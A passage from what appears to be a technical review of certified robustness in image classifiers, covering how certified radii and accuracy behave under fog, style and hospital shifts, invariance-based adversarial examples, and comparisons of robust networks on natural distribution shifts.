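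Qiao and colleagues tested a smoothed classifier on coloured MNIST digits in two classes, 0 to 4 and 5 to 9. In the training images, one colour usually went with each class, and in the test images the colours were reversed. The classifier had 21.0% accuracy and an average certified radius (ACR) of 0.07 on the test images, compared with 72.0% and 0.37 on digits without colour. Accuracy fell by 71%, while the mean radius of correct answers (ACR divided by accuracy) fell by about a third, from 0.51 to 0.33, so most of the decline in ACR came from wrong answers. The comparison is rough because 72% is low for MNIST, but 21% on a two-class task is much worse than guessing, which suggests that the classifier followed the colour. ACR counts a wrong answer as zero, so it can't show whether those wrong answers had large certificates.

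Accuracy and radius also move in opposite directions on familiar data. Sun, Mao and colleagues, the critics of ACR, compared training methods for smoothing on CIFAR-10. With σ = 1 they found:

| Training | Standard accuracy | ACR | Mean radius of correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 51.5% | 0.534 | 1.04 |
| SmoothAdv | 43.7% | 0.790 | 1.81 |
| MACER | 39.5% | 0.760 | 1.92 |
| Their own method | 42.0% | 0.844 | 2.01 |

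Their own method had the highest ACR because they designed it to exploit the measure. After an initial period of training, it discards the images that are hard for the network and trains more often on the easiest ones. ACR was 58% higher than with Gaussian training, but accuracy was 9.5 points lower. They warn that a face recognition system could score well on ACR while never learning to recognise some people's faces.

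Such choices are common. Sun, Mao and colleagues surveyed ten papers from 2020 to 2024 that customised their models and claimed the best results so far. Seven based the claim on ACR alone, without improving certified accuracy at every radius.

SmoothAdv and MACER had a higher ACR than Gaussian training under all 15 corruptions. But on unaltered images at σ = 0.25, Sun, Mao and colleagues measured accuracies of 73.4% for SmoothAdv, 78.7% for MACER and 81.3% for Gaussian training. An operator who chose a classifier by its ACR in fog would pick MACER, even though it was less accurate than Gaussian training on unaltered images. Sun, Mehra and colleagues chose not to report accuracy for their certified models, so it is unclear how much of the loss in fog came from wrong answers and how much from smaller radii.

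A researcher can avoid the ambiguity by reporting standard accuracy and the radii of correct answers separately for each kind of shifted data. A graph of certified accuracy against radius shows both. Its value at radius zero is the standard accuracy, and the area under it is the average certified radius (ACR).

### Why the two studies seem to disagree

How ACR was calculated may account for part of the difference between fog and the unseen styles. Alhamoud and colleagues describe it as the average radius "of correctly classified samples", so wrong answers may not have counted as zero. In that case, the 6% figure means only that correct answers kept most of their radius. If wrong answers did count as zero, the figure is harder to reconcile with the 18% fall in accuracy on noisy images, from 91.4% to 75.1%, because the mean radius of correct answers would have had to grow by about 14% on the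 unseen style. The 14% is approximate because the accuracies are for single noisy images, not majority votes.

Sun, Mehra and colleagues fixed the noise level σ at 0.25 for CIFAR-10. Alhamoud and colleagues instead tried several values and took the best certified accuracy at each radius, which gives the classifier more chances to do well.

The training data also differed. Photographs, cartoons and sketches show the same classes of object in different colours and textures, so training on all three prepares a network well for a fourth style. The CIFAR-10 networks were trained on one kind of photograph with one kind of noise, and they did well on the corruptions that resembled that noise.

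The shifts also differed. A sketch can have strong contrast, so smoothing noise may not hide its outlines, whereas fog makes the whole picture faint. The larger losses, 59% in fog and 70% with altered contrast, were for single corruptions. Over all 15, the classifier with Gaussian training lost 21% of its ACR on CIFAR-10, which is closer to the 6% loss on PACS.

So neither group's general conclusion applies to every shift. A certified classifier can keep most of its certified radius on images in an unfamiliar style but lose most of it on images with fog. Alhamoud and colleagues also found large losses when they moved from drawings to medical images, as the hospital result shows.

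### Accuracy of robust networks in new places

Alhamoud and colleagues also tested adversarially trained networks, which have no certificates. They used two training methods, PGD training and TRADES. PGD training finds damaging alterations by repeatedly taking small steps that increase the network's error, and trains the network on a mixture of altered and unaltered images. TRADES, introduced by Zhang and colleagues, penalises differences between the network's outputs on an image and on its altered copy. The alterations had an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255.

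The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over four training runs. The camera-trap images are photos of animals taken by automatic cameras. The new data come from places that the training data did not include.

| Data and training | Familiar, unaltered | Familiar, attacked | New, unaltered | New, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera traps, standard | 86.7 | 0.0 | 44.1 | 0.0 |
| Camera traps, PGD | 71.6 | 52.9 | 27.5 | 4.0 |
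| Camera traps, TRADES | 69.8 | 58.6 | 25.3 | 5.5 |
| PACS styles, standard | 94.7 | 1.6 | 80.2 | 0.3 |
| PACS styles, PGD | 92.8 | 76.0 | 75.3 | 56.7 |
| PACS styles, TRADES | 91.2 | 79.9 | 72.3 | 58.0 |
| Hospitals, standard | 97.5 | 0.4 | 93.6 | 0.1 |
| Hospitals, PGD | 95.3 | 83.3 | 91.4 | 61.0 |
| Hospitals, TRADES | 93.6 | 85.9 | 90.5 | 67.6 |

On camera-trap images from new places, adversarial training lowered accuracy by 17 to 19 points and gave almost no protection. TRADES raised accuracy under attack from 0% to 58.6% in familiar places but only to 5.5% in new ones. At the new hospital, by contrast, TRADES lowered ordinary accuracy by three points and raised accuracy under attack from 0.1% to 67.6%.

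In every case, the training method that was more robust on familiar data was also the more robust of the two on new data, but neither method was as accurate on new data as standard training. Earlier research had found that adversarial training improves accuracy on a new task if engineers then retrain the network on data from that task. Alhamoud and colleagues did not retrain their networks this way, and many operators cannot.

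Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2024), in *CTBENCH*, used MNIST-C, which has 15 kinds of corrupted digit, to test networks trained for certification by bound propagation. For each network they divided accuracy on corrupted digits by accuracy on clean ones. By this ratio, certified training usually did better than standard training, especially when the corruption reduced digits to their edges. The exception was brightness, on which both certified and adversarial training failed. The smoothed CIFAR-10 classifiers, by contrast, lost little of their ACR to brightness, so a corruption that is harmless to one kind of certified model may be serious for another.

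On MNIST the ratio is a fair guide, because all the networks start from similar accuracies of about 98% to 99.5%. Mao and colleagues report consistent results for CIFAR-10-C, but there the ratio can mislead, because it measures how much of its clean accuracy a network keeps, and the networks' clean accuracies differ widely. Their networks certified at ℓ∞ radius 8/255 have clean accuracies of 48% to 54%, compared with 91.3% for standard training. Even if a corruption didn't reduce the accuracy of the best certified network at all, the standard network would still be more accurate unless it lost over 40% of its own accuracy.

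### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Direct tests of certified classifiers on shifted data remain scarce. In *LipNeXt*, Hu and colleagues made their main comparisons on the standard CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet benchmarks. Even without a shift, standard accuracy kept rising but certified accuracy fell as they enlarged their networks further. They attribute this to the small datasets.

*Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) addresses a different kind of shift, which arises inside the smoothing method. Some smoothing methods use a second network to remove the noise from each noisy copy of an image before it is classified. The cleaned copies differ from real pictures, so the paper proposes training the classifier to handle that difference. Better performance on the cleaned copies doesn't imply better performance on pictures from a new camera or hospital.

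*When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) tests how stable a network's answers are under small changes to the input, which is related to certified robustness, though the paper has no certificates. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, stability was worse than softmax confidence at separating right answers from wrong ones, with an AUC of 73.7 against 81.5. Compared with the margin between the top two classes, stability did better by 5 to 11 points on four kinds of noise but worse by about 4 on blur.

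The same paper used each signal to estimate accuracy on the corrupted images without labels, as an operator would want to do after a shift. Estimates based on confidence were wrong by 4.9 percentage points on average and those based on stability by 12.4, so stability was a poor basis for estimating accuracy.

### Variation between random seeds

Certified robustness can also vary among networks trained on data from the same source. Le and Cao found that ten MNIST networks had almost identical accuracies but very different rates of certification. They repeated the experiment on pictures of the Martian surface from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, with networks that decided whether a picture showed frost, which matters for planning future missions. They shrank the pictures to 28 by 28 greyscale pixels and trained ten networks that differed only in random seed, stopping each at about 84% accuracy.

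Accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.2 percentage points, while the share of 100 test images that the verifier certified had one of 4.9 to 11.8 points, depending on the ℓ∞ radius. Le and Cao then split the 100 images into two halves and checked whether networks with a high certified share on the first half also had one on the second. The correlation between the halves was 0.97 to 0.99 for MNIST but ranged from 0.83 down to 0.31 for Mars frost.

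Both halves came from the same test set, so the low correlation reflects sampling variation, not distribution shift. At the radius with the lowest correlation, the networks certified 62% of images on average. With 50 images in each half, a rate of 62% has a standard error of about 7 points, slightly more than the standard deviation of 5.9 points among the ten networks. Some of this error affects all ten alike, because they classify the same images, but the rest can easily change their ranking. The MNIST networks differed by much more, with standard deviations of 20 to 29 points, so their ranking was stable.

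Test images also differ in how hard they are to certify. Mao and colleagues trained six MNIST networks with different certified methods and found 452 of 10,000 test images that none of the six could certify at a radius of 0.3. If the networks had failed independently, the expected number would have been zero. Every network will score lower on a sample that contains more of these images.

Le and Cao compare their results with 11 papers on certified robustness that reported improvements of 2 to 10 points without confidence intervals, and they consider such improvements unconvincing. However, they trained their own networks in the ordinary way, and networks trained for certification may vary less. Even so, researchers measuring the effect of a shift should test the same networks on familiar and shifted data, and repeat the comparison with several seeds. Otherwise, a small difference such as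 FourierMix's gain from 0.439 to 0.444 could come from the training run or the choice of images.

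## Experiments with inputs constructed to be wrong yet certified

The altered and unfamiliar images in the experiments so far came from cameras, hospitals or standard corruption programs. Other researchers have deliberately built images that a certified classifier gets wrong while its certificates stay valid. One way is to change an image's true class without leaving the certified ball, so that the classifier keeps an answer that is no longer right. Another is to keep the true class but move the image far outside the ball, to a place where the classifier gives a wrong answer and certifies it.

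### Changing the true class inside the ball

In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) study invariance-based adversarial examples, which are inputs altered so that their true class changes but the classifier's output does not. In one example, changing 20 pixels turns a handwritten three into a five, but overly robust classifiers still classify it as a three. Of the three definitions of failure, only the error-region definition counts this as a failure. If a classifier is certified to output "three" throughout a ball around a three, and that ball contains a genuine five, it must misclassify the five.

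Choosing a smaller radius does not fully solve the problem. Suppose a change of size 4 turns an image of a three into a five, while a smudge of size 6 leaves it an obvious three. A classifier certified at radius 3 may still misread the smudged three, while one certified at radius 6 reads it correctly but also calls the five a three. No single radius rules out both errors, because the harmless smudge is larger than the change that alters the digit.

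This happens whenever the distance measure doesn't match the true classes. Tramèr and colleagues call a distance aligned if, for every input, all inputs of the same class are closer than any input of another class. Pixel distances are far from aligned. Replacing the bird with a pineapple in an ImageNet photograph of a goldfinch is a change of ℓ2 length 19, while random noise of the same length is imperceptible.

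Their Lemma 4 shows that building a perfectly aligned distance is as hard as building a perfect classifier, so nobody should expect to find one. Given an aligned distance, we could store one example of each class and assign every new input to the class of the nearest example. This would always give the right answer, because the example from the correct class is always the closest. Conversely, given a perfect classifier, we could define an aligned distance as 0 between two inputs that it puts in the same class and 1 otherwise.

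Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023) defend certification in *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* but accept that nobody can formally specify visual similarity in general. A second network could judge whether two images look alike, but an attacker might fool both networks at once, and a certificate that relied on the second network would not be a proof. They therefore argue for norm balls as a minimum requirement that researchers can state exactly.

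### Altered digits and human judges

The same five researchers made an earlier version of the argument in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019), which uses a simple classifier to show how the failure comes about. The classifier first rounds every pixel of an MNIST digit to black or white at a threshold of 0.5. Most MNIST pixels are already close to 0 or 1, so a change of less than 0.5 rarely survives the rounding, and the classifier is very robust in the ℓ∞ norm. But if someone turns a one into a four by adding grey strokes of brightness 0.4, a person sees a four, while the rounding erases the strokes and the classifier still receives a one.

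In their main experiment, Tramèr and colleagues altered 100 MNIST test images with a program that moved each one towards a similar image of a different digit. One of the researchers also altered 50 images by hand. Forty people then labelled a mixture of altered and unaltered digits. The researchers counted an alteration as successful if at least 70% of the people who saw it agreed on a new digit.

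| Limit on the change | Made by | Images in which people saw a new digit |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ radius 0.3 | Program | 21% |
| ℓ∞ radius 0.3 | Hand | 26% |
| ℓ∞ radius 0.4 | Program | 37% |
| ℓ∞ radius 0.4 | Hand | 88% |

In a separate test that limited the number of altered pixels, the program changed about 26 of the 784 pixels on average in its successful images, and people saw a new digit 55% of the time.

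The researchers then tested a network trained with CROWN-IBP, a bound-propagation method, on the images. Its certified accuracy on MNIST was 87% at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.4. On the program's 100 images at that radius, the network's answer matched the original label 96% of the time but the human label only 63% (the paper's introduction gives 60%). On the hand-made images, it matched the human label 12% of the time, about as often as random guessing would.

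A network that never changed its answer would get almost the same scores. It would be right on 63% of the program's images and 12% of the hand-made ones, because people saw a new digit in the other 37% and 88%. The experiment therefore measures how often the true class can change within the ball. The researchers did not need to know anything about this network to produce the images, and the result should be similar for any accurate network with certificates at that radius.

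The certificates in this experiment are for the original digits. If an original is certified at radius 0.4 and the altered copy lies 0.3 away, everything within 0.1 of the copy is inside the original's certified ball, so the copy is itself certified at a radius of at least 0.1. The program always moved the image by the full distance allowed, which put the copy at the edge of the ball. The original certificate guarantees the classifier's answer at that edge but not past it.

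### Does robust training make this worse?

Tramèr and colleagues also compared robust networks with an undefended one, using only the altered images in which people saw a new digit. At radius 0.3, the undefended network recognized the new digit in 33% of these images, while a network adversarially trained at that radius recognized it in none. At 0.4, the figures were 51% and 16%. Networks trained against larger changes did progressively worse.

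This comparison is weaker evidence than the certified result. The program produced only about 21 successful images at radius 0.3, so 33% is about seven images. In the 2019 version, Jacobsen and colleagues used a different undefended network, which got every ℓ∞ image wrong, as did nearly all the robust networks.

Rauter, Nocker and colleagues (2023) repeated the comparison in *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples*, using their own network and 100 hand-altered digits supplied by Tramèr's group. Adversarial training raised the network's accuracy under ordinary attacks from 0% to 88.9%, but lowered its agreement with people on the altered digits from 80.0% to 57.9%. These results support the claim that the two kinds of robustness conflict, at least on MNIST.

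Training on both kinds of altered image gave a compromise, with 79.0% accuracy under ordinary attack and 71.0% agreement with people. This training required ten people to label 500 altered digits. When Rauter and colleagues retrained the undefended network, its accuracy on unaltered digits fell from 99.9% to 95.0% with the human labels and to 7.9% with labels assigned by the program.

### Why the test set doesn't reveal the problem

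Tramèr and colleagues use an artificial task, adapted from one by Tsipras and colleagues, to explain how a network this insensitive can still classify the test set well. The true class is +1 or −1. The first feature is half the true class, +0.5 or −0.5, so its sign always gives the right answer. The second feature is +1 or −1. In the world at large, it matches the true class only slightly more often than chance, say 50.5% of the time. In the dataset, it matches about 95% of the time because the people who assembled the dataset removed unusual examples.

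A classifier that uses only the second feature scores about 95% on the test set and has a valid ℓ∞ certificate at radius 0.99 for every input. But changing the first feature, which the classifier ignores, by just over 0.5 reverses the true class. An attacker can therefore make the classifier wrong on every input without invalidating a certificate. Even without an attacker, its accuracy drops to 50.5% on inputs from the world at large.

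MNIST contains features of this kind. The number of pixels brighter than 0.5 helps predict whether a digit is an eight, and changes of up to 0.4 hardly affect the count, since a black pixel can only rise to 0.4. The count is presumably a poor guide across all the ways people draw digits. Tramèr and colleagues found that rotating and shifting the training images made robust networks agree with people more often, but networks trained against large changes still did worse than the undefended network.

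### Moving outside the ball without changing the meaning

In *Breaking certified defenses*, Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020) took the opposite approach and looked for altered images that appeared natural but received a wrong label with a strong certificate. Most attacks keep the change small in some norm, but theirs allowed large changes as long as they were smooth and left the colour balance nearly intact. Such changes resemble uneven shading across a picture and can be large without attracting attention.

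The first attacks were on smoothed classifiers built with Cohen and colleagues' method. The attack had two versions, and the less restricted one succeeded on every image for which the classifier had not abstained. The table compares mean certified radii.

| Test set | Noise level σ | Natural images | Altered images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
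| CIFAR-10 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| ImageNet | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| ImageNet | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.38 |
| ImageNet | 1.00 | 1.04 | 0.64 |

On CIFAR-10, the altured images had larger certified radii than the natural ones at every noise level. Ghiasi and colleagues write that the altered images had larger radii on average across their classifiers, but on ImageNet the radii were about equal at σ = 0.25 and much smaller for the altered images at the two higher noise levels. The ImageNet results may partly be because they tried only ten of the 999 possible wrong classes, to save computing time, whereas CIFAR-10 has only nine.

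The CIFAR-10 result undermines an obvious defence, rejecting inputs with small certified radii. At σ = 0.5, the radii of the altered images had a standard deviation of 0.14, against 0.23 for natural ones. If both sets of radii roughly followed a bell curve, a minimum radius of 0.47 would reject about half of the natural images and only a tenth of the altered ones. Attacked inputs tend to have smaller radii, which Cullen and colleagues treat as a heuristic in their position paper, but this tendency can disappear when the attacker aims for a large radius.

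Ghiasi and colleagues also attacked networks trained with CROWN-IBP on CIFAR-10. In their results, the share of altered images that were wrong and certified was higher than the share of natural images that were right and certified:

| ℓ∞ radius | Networks | Natural images, right and certified | Altered images, wrong and certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 9 small | 42.5% | 46.1% |
| 2/255 | 8 large | 46.1% | 50.2% |
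| 8/255 | 9 small | 27.9% | 33.1% |
| 8/255 | 8 large | 28.8% | 32.7% |

These percentages are 100 minus the paper's error rates. The paper's text gives roughly 15% for altered images at 2/255, which does not match its table.

Unlike Tramèr's group, Ghiasi and colleagues report no study with human viewers. They judged from the images that the changes were hard to notice and did not alter the meaning. Many of the published examples look natural, but nobody counted how many of the rest do.

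An attacker can cause a certified error with smaller changes. Cullen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Et Tu Certifications*, looked for the smallest alteration that produces a wrong but certified answer. Using the certificates to guide the search, they found the smallest alteration 74% more often than comparable attacks and reduced the median size of the change by more than 10%. They recommend keeping certificates confidential. The altered inputs still lay outside the certified balls of the originals, as they must if those certificates are valid.

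### Were the certificates false?

None of these experiments disproved a certificate, as Ghiasi and colleagues themselves say. In the MNIST experiment, the network's answer stayed the same throughout the ball, as guaranteed. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, the certificate for an altered image guaranteed a constant answer only near that image, and the original was too far away to be covered.

Mangal and colleagues prove two theorems that show how much this reply achieves. Theorem 5.4 gives the familiar guarantee that if a system answers only when it can certify its input at radius ε, no attacker limited to changes of that size can have altered the answer. The smooth alterations do not contradict the theorem, because they are much larger than ε. But an operator can rely on the guarantee only if something limits real attackers to changes of that size, and an attacker who only wants the image to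 look normal has no such limit.

Theorem 5.3 states that if an attacker can alter inputs by at most ε, the classifier's accuracy on the altered inputs will not fall below its certified accuracy on the original distribution. The theorem assumes that the true class stays the same throughout the ball of radius ε around each input. The hand-made digits violate that assumption at radius 0.4, so a network with 87% certified accuracy can be right on only 12% of the altered images. The 87% correctly measures how often the network keeps the original label, but it overstates accuracy under attack if the altered images are labeled by what people see in them.

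The reply also assumes that the software computes certificates correctly. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) describes three ways to exploit an existing certifier for Lipschitz networks. Two relied on programming errors, and the third relied on rounding in the computer's arithmetic. One of the errors let someone who chose a network's initial weights obtain false certificates for inputs at which the trained network was not robust. Neither of the 2020 experiments depended on such a flaw.

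### Was the radius too large?

A second reply is that 0.4 is an unreasonable radius for MNIST. At that distance, an attacker can turn every black pixel into 0.4 and every white one into 0.6, which reduces a digit's contrast to a fifth of the original. With a radius of 0.5, the attacker could turn every image the same uniform grey. It is therefore unsurprising that a person allowed to make changes this large can draw a different digit.

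This objection is a good reason not to treat the 12% figure as typical of certified networks, but it does not remove the problem. Researchers also certify MNIST networks at 0.3, where people saw a new digit in 21% to 26% of the altered images. At 0.1 the evidence is indirect. Tramèr and colleagues found that networks trained against changes below 0.1 did worse than undefended ones, but they measured this on images with much larger changes than the networks were trained to resist.

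The objection is strong for ImageNet. Turning the goldfinch into a pineapple takes an ℓ2 distance of 19, and a hermit crab into a strawberry 22. The largest radius for which Cohen and colleagues reported certified accuracy in the earlier table was 3. Pictures with very small objects may be an exception, since a small change can cover the object.

In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) later found the problem on CIFAR-10 at the standard ℓ∞ radius of 8/255. They attacked an adversarially trained network on all 10,000 test images and fooled it on 2,629. Three members of the team and GPT-4 then classified the altered versions of those images. By the team's criteria, 727 no longer fitted their original labels. Most of these had become ambiguous, but for 39% of the 727, or about 284, most of the people gave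 the same new answer as the network.

The benchmark counted those 284 images as failures, although the network's answer matched what people saw. A network certified at 8/255 on the originals would have had to give the altered images the original labels. About 3% of the test images have a picture of a different class within the standard radius, and there may be more, because the team examined only images that the benchmark counted as failures for this network. The estimate is rough because it relies on the judgments of three people who worked on the project, and it doesn't show whether current certified networks are certified on these images.

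This finding is consistent with the wide gap that Yang and colleagues measured between CIFAR-10 images of different classes, because they compared images within the dataset, and an attacker can produce images that are not in it. MNIST also has a wide gap, with no test image within 0.8 of a training image of another class, yet people could recognise new digits at a distance of 0.3. A gap between the dataset's classes therefore doesn't prove that every image in a ball has the same true class.

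One response is to let the required label vary within the ball. Addepalli, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds*, found that raising the radius of ordinary adversarial training from 8/255 to 16/255 lowered accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images from 81.1% to 64.9%. They attribute the drop to training on labels that conflict with the image, such as "frog" for an altered frog that already looks partly like a deer. Their method still requires the original label for alterations that probably preserve the class, but not for those that may change it. It produces no certificates, and it assumes that 8/255 is a safe radius, which later results from Bartoldson and colleagues call into question.

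A safe radius may also differ from one image to another. Jacobsen and colleagues found that some pairs of digits are much easier to turn into each other than other pairs, so a radius that suits most digits can be too large for a 1 that resembles a 7. Cullen and colleagues point out that a reported certified radius of 2 means little unless the reader knows whether other images lie within that distance.

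### How often would such inputs occur?

The third reply is that deliberately constructed inputs don't show how often certified errors will occur in use. This is right about frequency. The 12% and the 46% measure how well a search for such inputs succeeded, and ordinary variation doesn't involve a search. If random noise as large as the change that turned a goldfinch into a pineapple is added instead, the image is still a goldfinch. For a system with no attackers, the error rate has to be measured on the inputs it actually receives. Certified errors are common on ordinary inputs too, as Zargarbashi and colleagues found with unaltered ImageNet photographs.

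Ghiasi and colleagues' smooth shading resembles fog, which also varies slowly across a picture. Fog greatly reduced the average certified radius (ACR) of Sun, Mehra and colleagues' smoothed classifiers, but ACR does not show how many of the mistakes in fog were certified. Unlike Ghiasi and colleagues' shading, natural shading is also not chosen to push an image deep into the wrong class.

The reply is much weaker when someone stands to gain from an error, because the attacker then decides how often such inputs arrive. Cullen and colleagues agree that a certificate can improve security without making it complete, but they expect people who hear the word "guarantee" to drop other precautions. A certificate does obstruct an attacker who can make only small changes. On the smoothed classifiers, though, an attacker free to make large, smooth changes found a certified error for nearly every image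 on which the system didn't abstain.

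## Comparisons of many robust models under natural shift

The direct tests of certified classifiers on shifted data covered only a few models. Other researchers have compared dozens or hundreds of networks on shifted photographs, but nearly all the robust ones were adversarially trained and had no certificates. The results are still relevant because several certified methods, including SmoothAdv and MTL-IBP, use adversarial training. Adversarial and certified training both penalise a network for changing its answer when the pixels change slightly, and the comparisons show how that penalty affects accuracy on other data. They can't show how large certificates would be on shifted images or how many wrong answers would be certified.

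### Effective robustness

Robust networks are usually less accurate on familiar data, which makes their accuracy on shifted data hard to interpret. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, introduced two measures to deal with this. They first fit a curve, β, through the results of ordinary networks, which predicts accuracy on shifted data from accuracy on familiar data. A network's effective robustness is the amount by which it beats that prediction:

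ρ = shifted accuracy − β(familiar accuracy).

Relative robustness, τ, is the network's shifted accuracy minus that of the same network without the robust training.

Suppose robust training lowers a network's accuracy from 90% to 80% on familiar inputs and from 76% to 75% on shifted inputs. These accuracies come from an example by Taori and colleagues, but the predictions in the table are invented.

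| Network | Familiar accuracy | Shifted accuracy | Prediction, β | Effective robustness, ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90% | 76% | 76% | 0 |
| Robust | 80% | 75% | 65% | +10 |

The robust network loses only 5 points to the shift, while the ordinary one loses 14. The robust network is also 10 points more accurate on shifted data than a typical network with 80% accuracy on familiar data, so its effective robustness is 10. But its relative robustness is 75 − 76 = −1, and an operator would get better accuracy on both kinds of data from the ordinary network. Taori and colleagues therefore require a useful method to have positive effective and relative robustness.

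### Synthetic and natural shifts

Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet networks under 213 conditions. Eighty-six of the networks used adversarial training, special data augmentation or another method meant to improve robustness. The synthetic shifts altered existing images through changes such as noise, simulated fog and adversarial attacks. The natural shifts used unmodified photographs from test sets including ImageNetV2, which was built by repeating ImageNet's original procedure, and ObjectNet, for which people photographed household objects at home from unusual angles and against varied backgrounds.

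For ordinary networks, accuracy on familiar images closely predicted accuracy on the natural shifts, with an r² of 1.00 on ImageNetV2 and 0.95 on ObjectNet. (An r² of 1 means the points lie exactly on the fitted curve, and 0 means the curve explains none of the variation.) Most of the robust networks lay close to the same curve. Effective robustness on ImageNetV2 had a correlation of only 0.24 with effective robustness to synthetic corruptions and −0.05 with effective robustness to adversarial attacks. Unusual resistance to attack therefore did not predict unusually high accuracy on new photographs.

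Video was an exception, with adversarially trained networks averaging 6.7 points of effective robustness on one dataset and 4.9 on another. Taori and colleagues measured accuracy on single frames, then on the worst frame among the near-identical ones around each. This is the closest of the natural shifts to what a certificate covers, since neighbouring frames differ little and the score depends on the worst of them. Even so, relative robustness for the ResNet-50 networks averaged −8.5 and −0.7 points on the two datasets. Adversarial training made their answers more consistent from frame to frame but left them less accurate on the worst frame than ordinary networks.

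The results were better on ImageNet-R, a collection of paintings, cartoons, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet classes. One adversarially trained network had an effective robustness of 22.7 points and a relative robustness of 5.7 points on these images, so it classified them more accurately than the ordinary version did.

Training on more varied data was the only method that helped on several natural shifts, and the gains were mostly small. The best network trained this way lost 7.5 points of accuracy on ImageNetV2, compared with an expected 8.6. Another, trained on 300 million images, had an effective robustness of −0.23 points, meaning it did slightly worse than expected. *Models Out of Line* (2022) described networks with effective robustness as exceedingly rare and found that no single measure, including accuracy on familiar data, predicted performance on every shift.

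### Why robust training can increase reliance on backgrounds

*Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* (Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi, 2022) explains how robust training could make a network worse on some natural shifts. The paper distinguishes core features, which determine the class, from spurious features, which only tend to accompany it. In a photograph of a duck, the bird's shape is a core feature and the water behind it is a spurious one.

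The proof is for linear regression, and a case with two features shows the mechanism. Suppose a model predicts a number s from an object feature and a background feature, both of which always equal s in the training data. Any two weights that add up to 1 give a perfect prediction. An attacker who can move the input by an ℓ2 distance of ε can shift the prediction by up to ε times the length of the weight vector. That length is 1 if all the weight is on the object, but √(¼ + ¼) ≈ 0.71 if the weights are ½ and ½, so the same attacker can shift the second model's prediction 29% less. Adversarial training therefore favours the model that uses the background, because the attacker has to split a fixed distance between two features. If the background stops matching the object in a new setting, half of that model's weight is on an irrelevant feature.

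Splitting the weight equally between the object and background features doesn't help against an ℓ∞ attacker, who can change both by ε at once and shift the prediction by ε × (½ + ½) = ε. The background helps only if it varies on a larger scale than the object. For example, if the background feature equals 3s, a model can predict s from it with a weight of ⅓, and the attacker can shift the prediction by only ε/3.

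Moayeri and colleagues then tested 20 adversarially trained ImageNet networks. They trained ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 against ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks of five sizes. One test, ImageNet-9, pastes objects onto backgrounds from other pictures of the same class or from random pictures. Nine of the ten ℓ2 networks lost more accuracy on random backgrounds than the ordinary networks did, but only five of the ten ℓ∞ networks did. One of the ℓ2 ResNet-50 networks lost 18.9% of its accuracy, compared with 9.7% for the ordinary ResNet-50. In a second test, which put land birds on water and water birds on land, all ten ℓ2 networks and six of the ℓ∞ networks lost more accuracy on the swapped backgrounds than their ordinary counterparts did.

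On ObjectNet, but not on ImageNet-C, the adversarially trained networks lost more accuracy than their lower ImageNet scores would predict. ImageNet-C applies the same 15 kinds of corruption as CIFAR-10-C to ImageNet pictures. Moayeri and colleagues attribute the difference to ObjectNet removing the familiar backgrounds that corruption leaves in place. ObjectNet also changes the viewpoint and rotation of the objects, so the tests with pasted backgrounds are stronger evidence for this explanation.

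A further experiment showed that a spurious feature can make a network more robust. Moayeri and colleagues gave most CIFAR-10 images in five classes a slight red tint and most images in the other five a green one. The more reliably the tint matched the class, the more accurate the networks were under attack, as long as the test images had the same tints.

The effect was most consistent for ℓ2 training, and smoothing and most Lipschitz networks also provide certificates in the ℓ2 norm. This is a good reason to test certified classifiers on changed backgrounds, but it doesn't show how much accuracy they would lose, since a smoothed or Lipschitz network may learn different features from an adversarially trained ResNet.

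### Losses in fog, gains in noise

Averages over many shifts can hide large losses on a few. In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) compared an ordinary CIFAR-10 network with one trained adversarially and two trained on images with Gaussian noise. The standard deviation of the noise varied from image to image, up to 0.1 for one network and 0.4 for the other. The table gives accuracy in per cent on CIFAR-10-C, averaged over the five severities except in the first two rows.

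| Test images | Ordinary | Adversarial | Noise up to 0.1 | Noise up to 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest contrast change | 85.7 | 55.3 | 19.4 | 18.0 |
| Strongest fog | 76.6 | 44.2 | 38.0 | 24.0 |
| Shot noise | 59.3 | 82.8 | 91.8 | 84.6 |
| Pixelation | 74.0 | 85.3 | 89.0 | 81.2 |
| JPEG compression | 77.2 | 85.4 | 90.0 | 82.9 |
| Mean over corruptions | 76.3 | 80.9 | 81.2 | 74.7 |

Adversarial training raised mean accuracy by almost five points. It raised accuracy on glass blur from 51.1% to 80.2% but lowered it by 30 points under the strongest contrast change.

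The two noise-trained networks help explain why smoothed classifiers do badly in fog. The tests by Sun, Mehra and colleagues did not separate the effect of training on noise from the effect of adding noise to each image before classification. Ford and colleagues' networks classified each image without added noise, yet they were less than 20% accurate under the strongest contrast change, so training on noise can by itself cause a large loss of accuracy.

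The gains on noisy images have a geometric explanation. If the boundary between two classes is flat, the error rate on noisy copies of an image determines how far the image is from the boundary. A flat boundary is also the worst case behind the smoothing certificate. Ford and colleagues found that real networks came close to this relationship, so training that moves the boundary away from the image should reduce errors both under attack and in noise. The argument doesn't extend to fog, which shifts every image in a similar direction rather than a random one.

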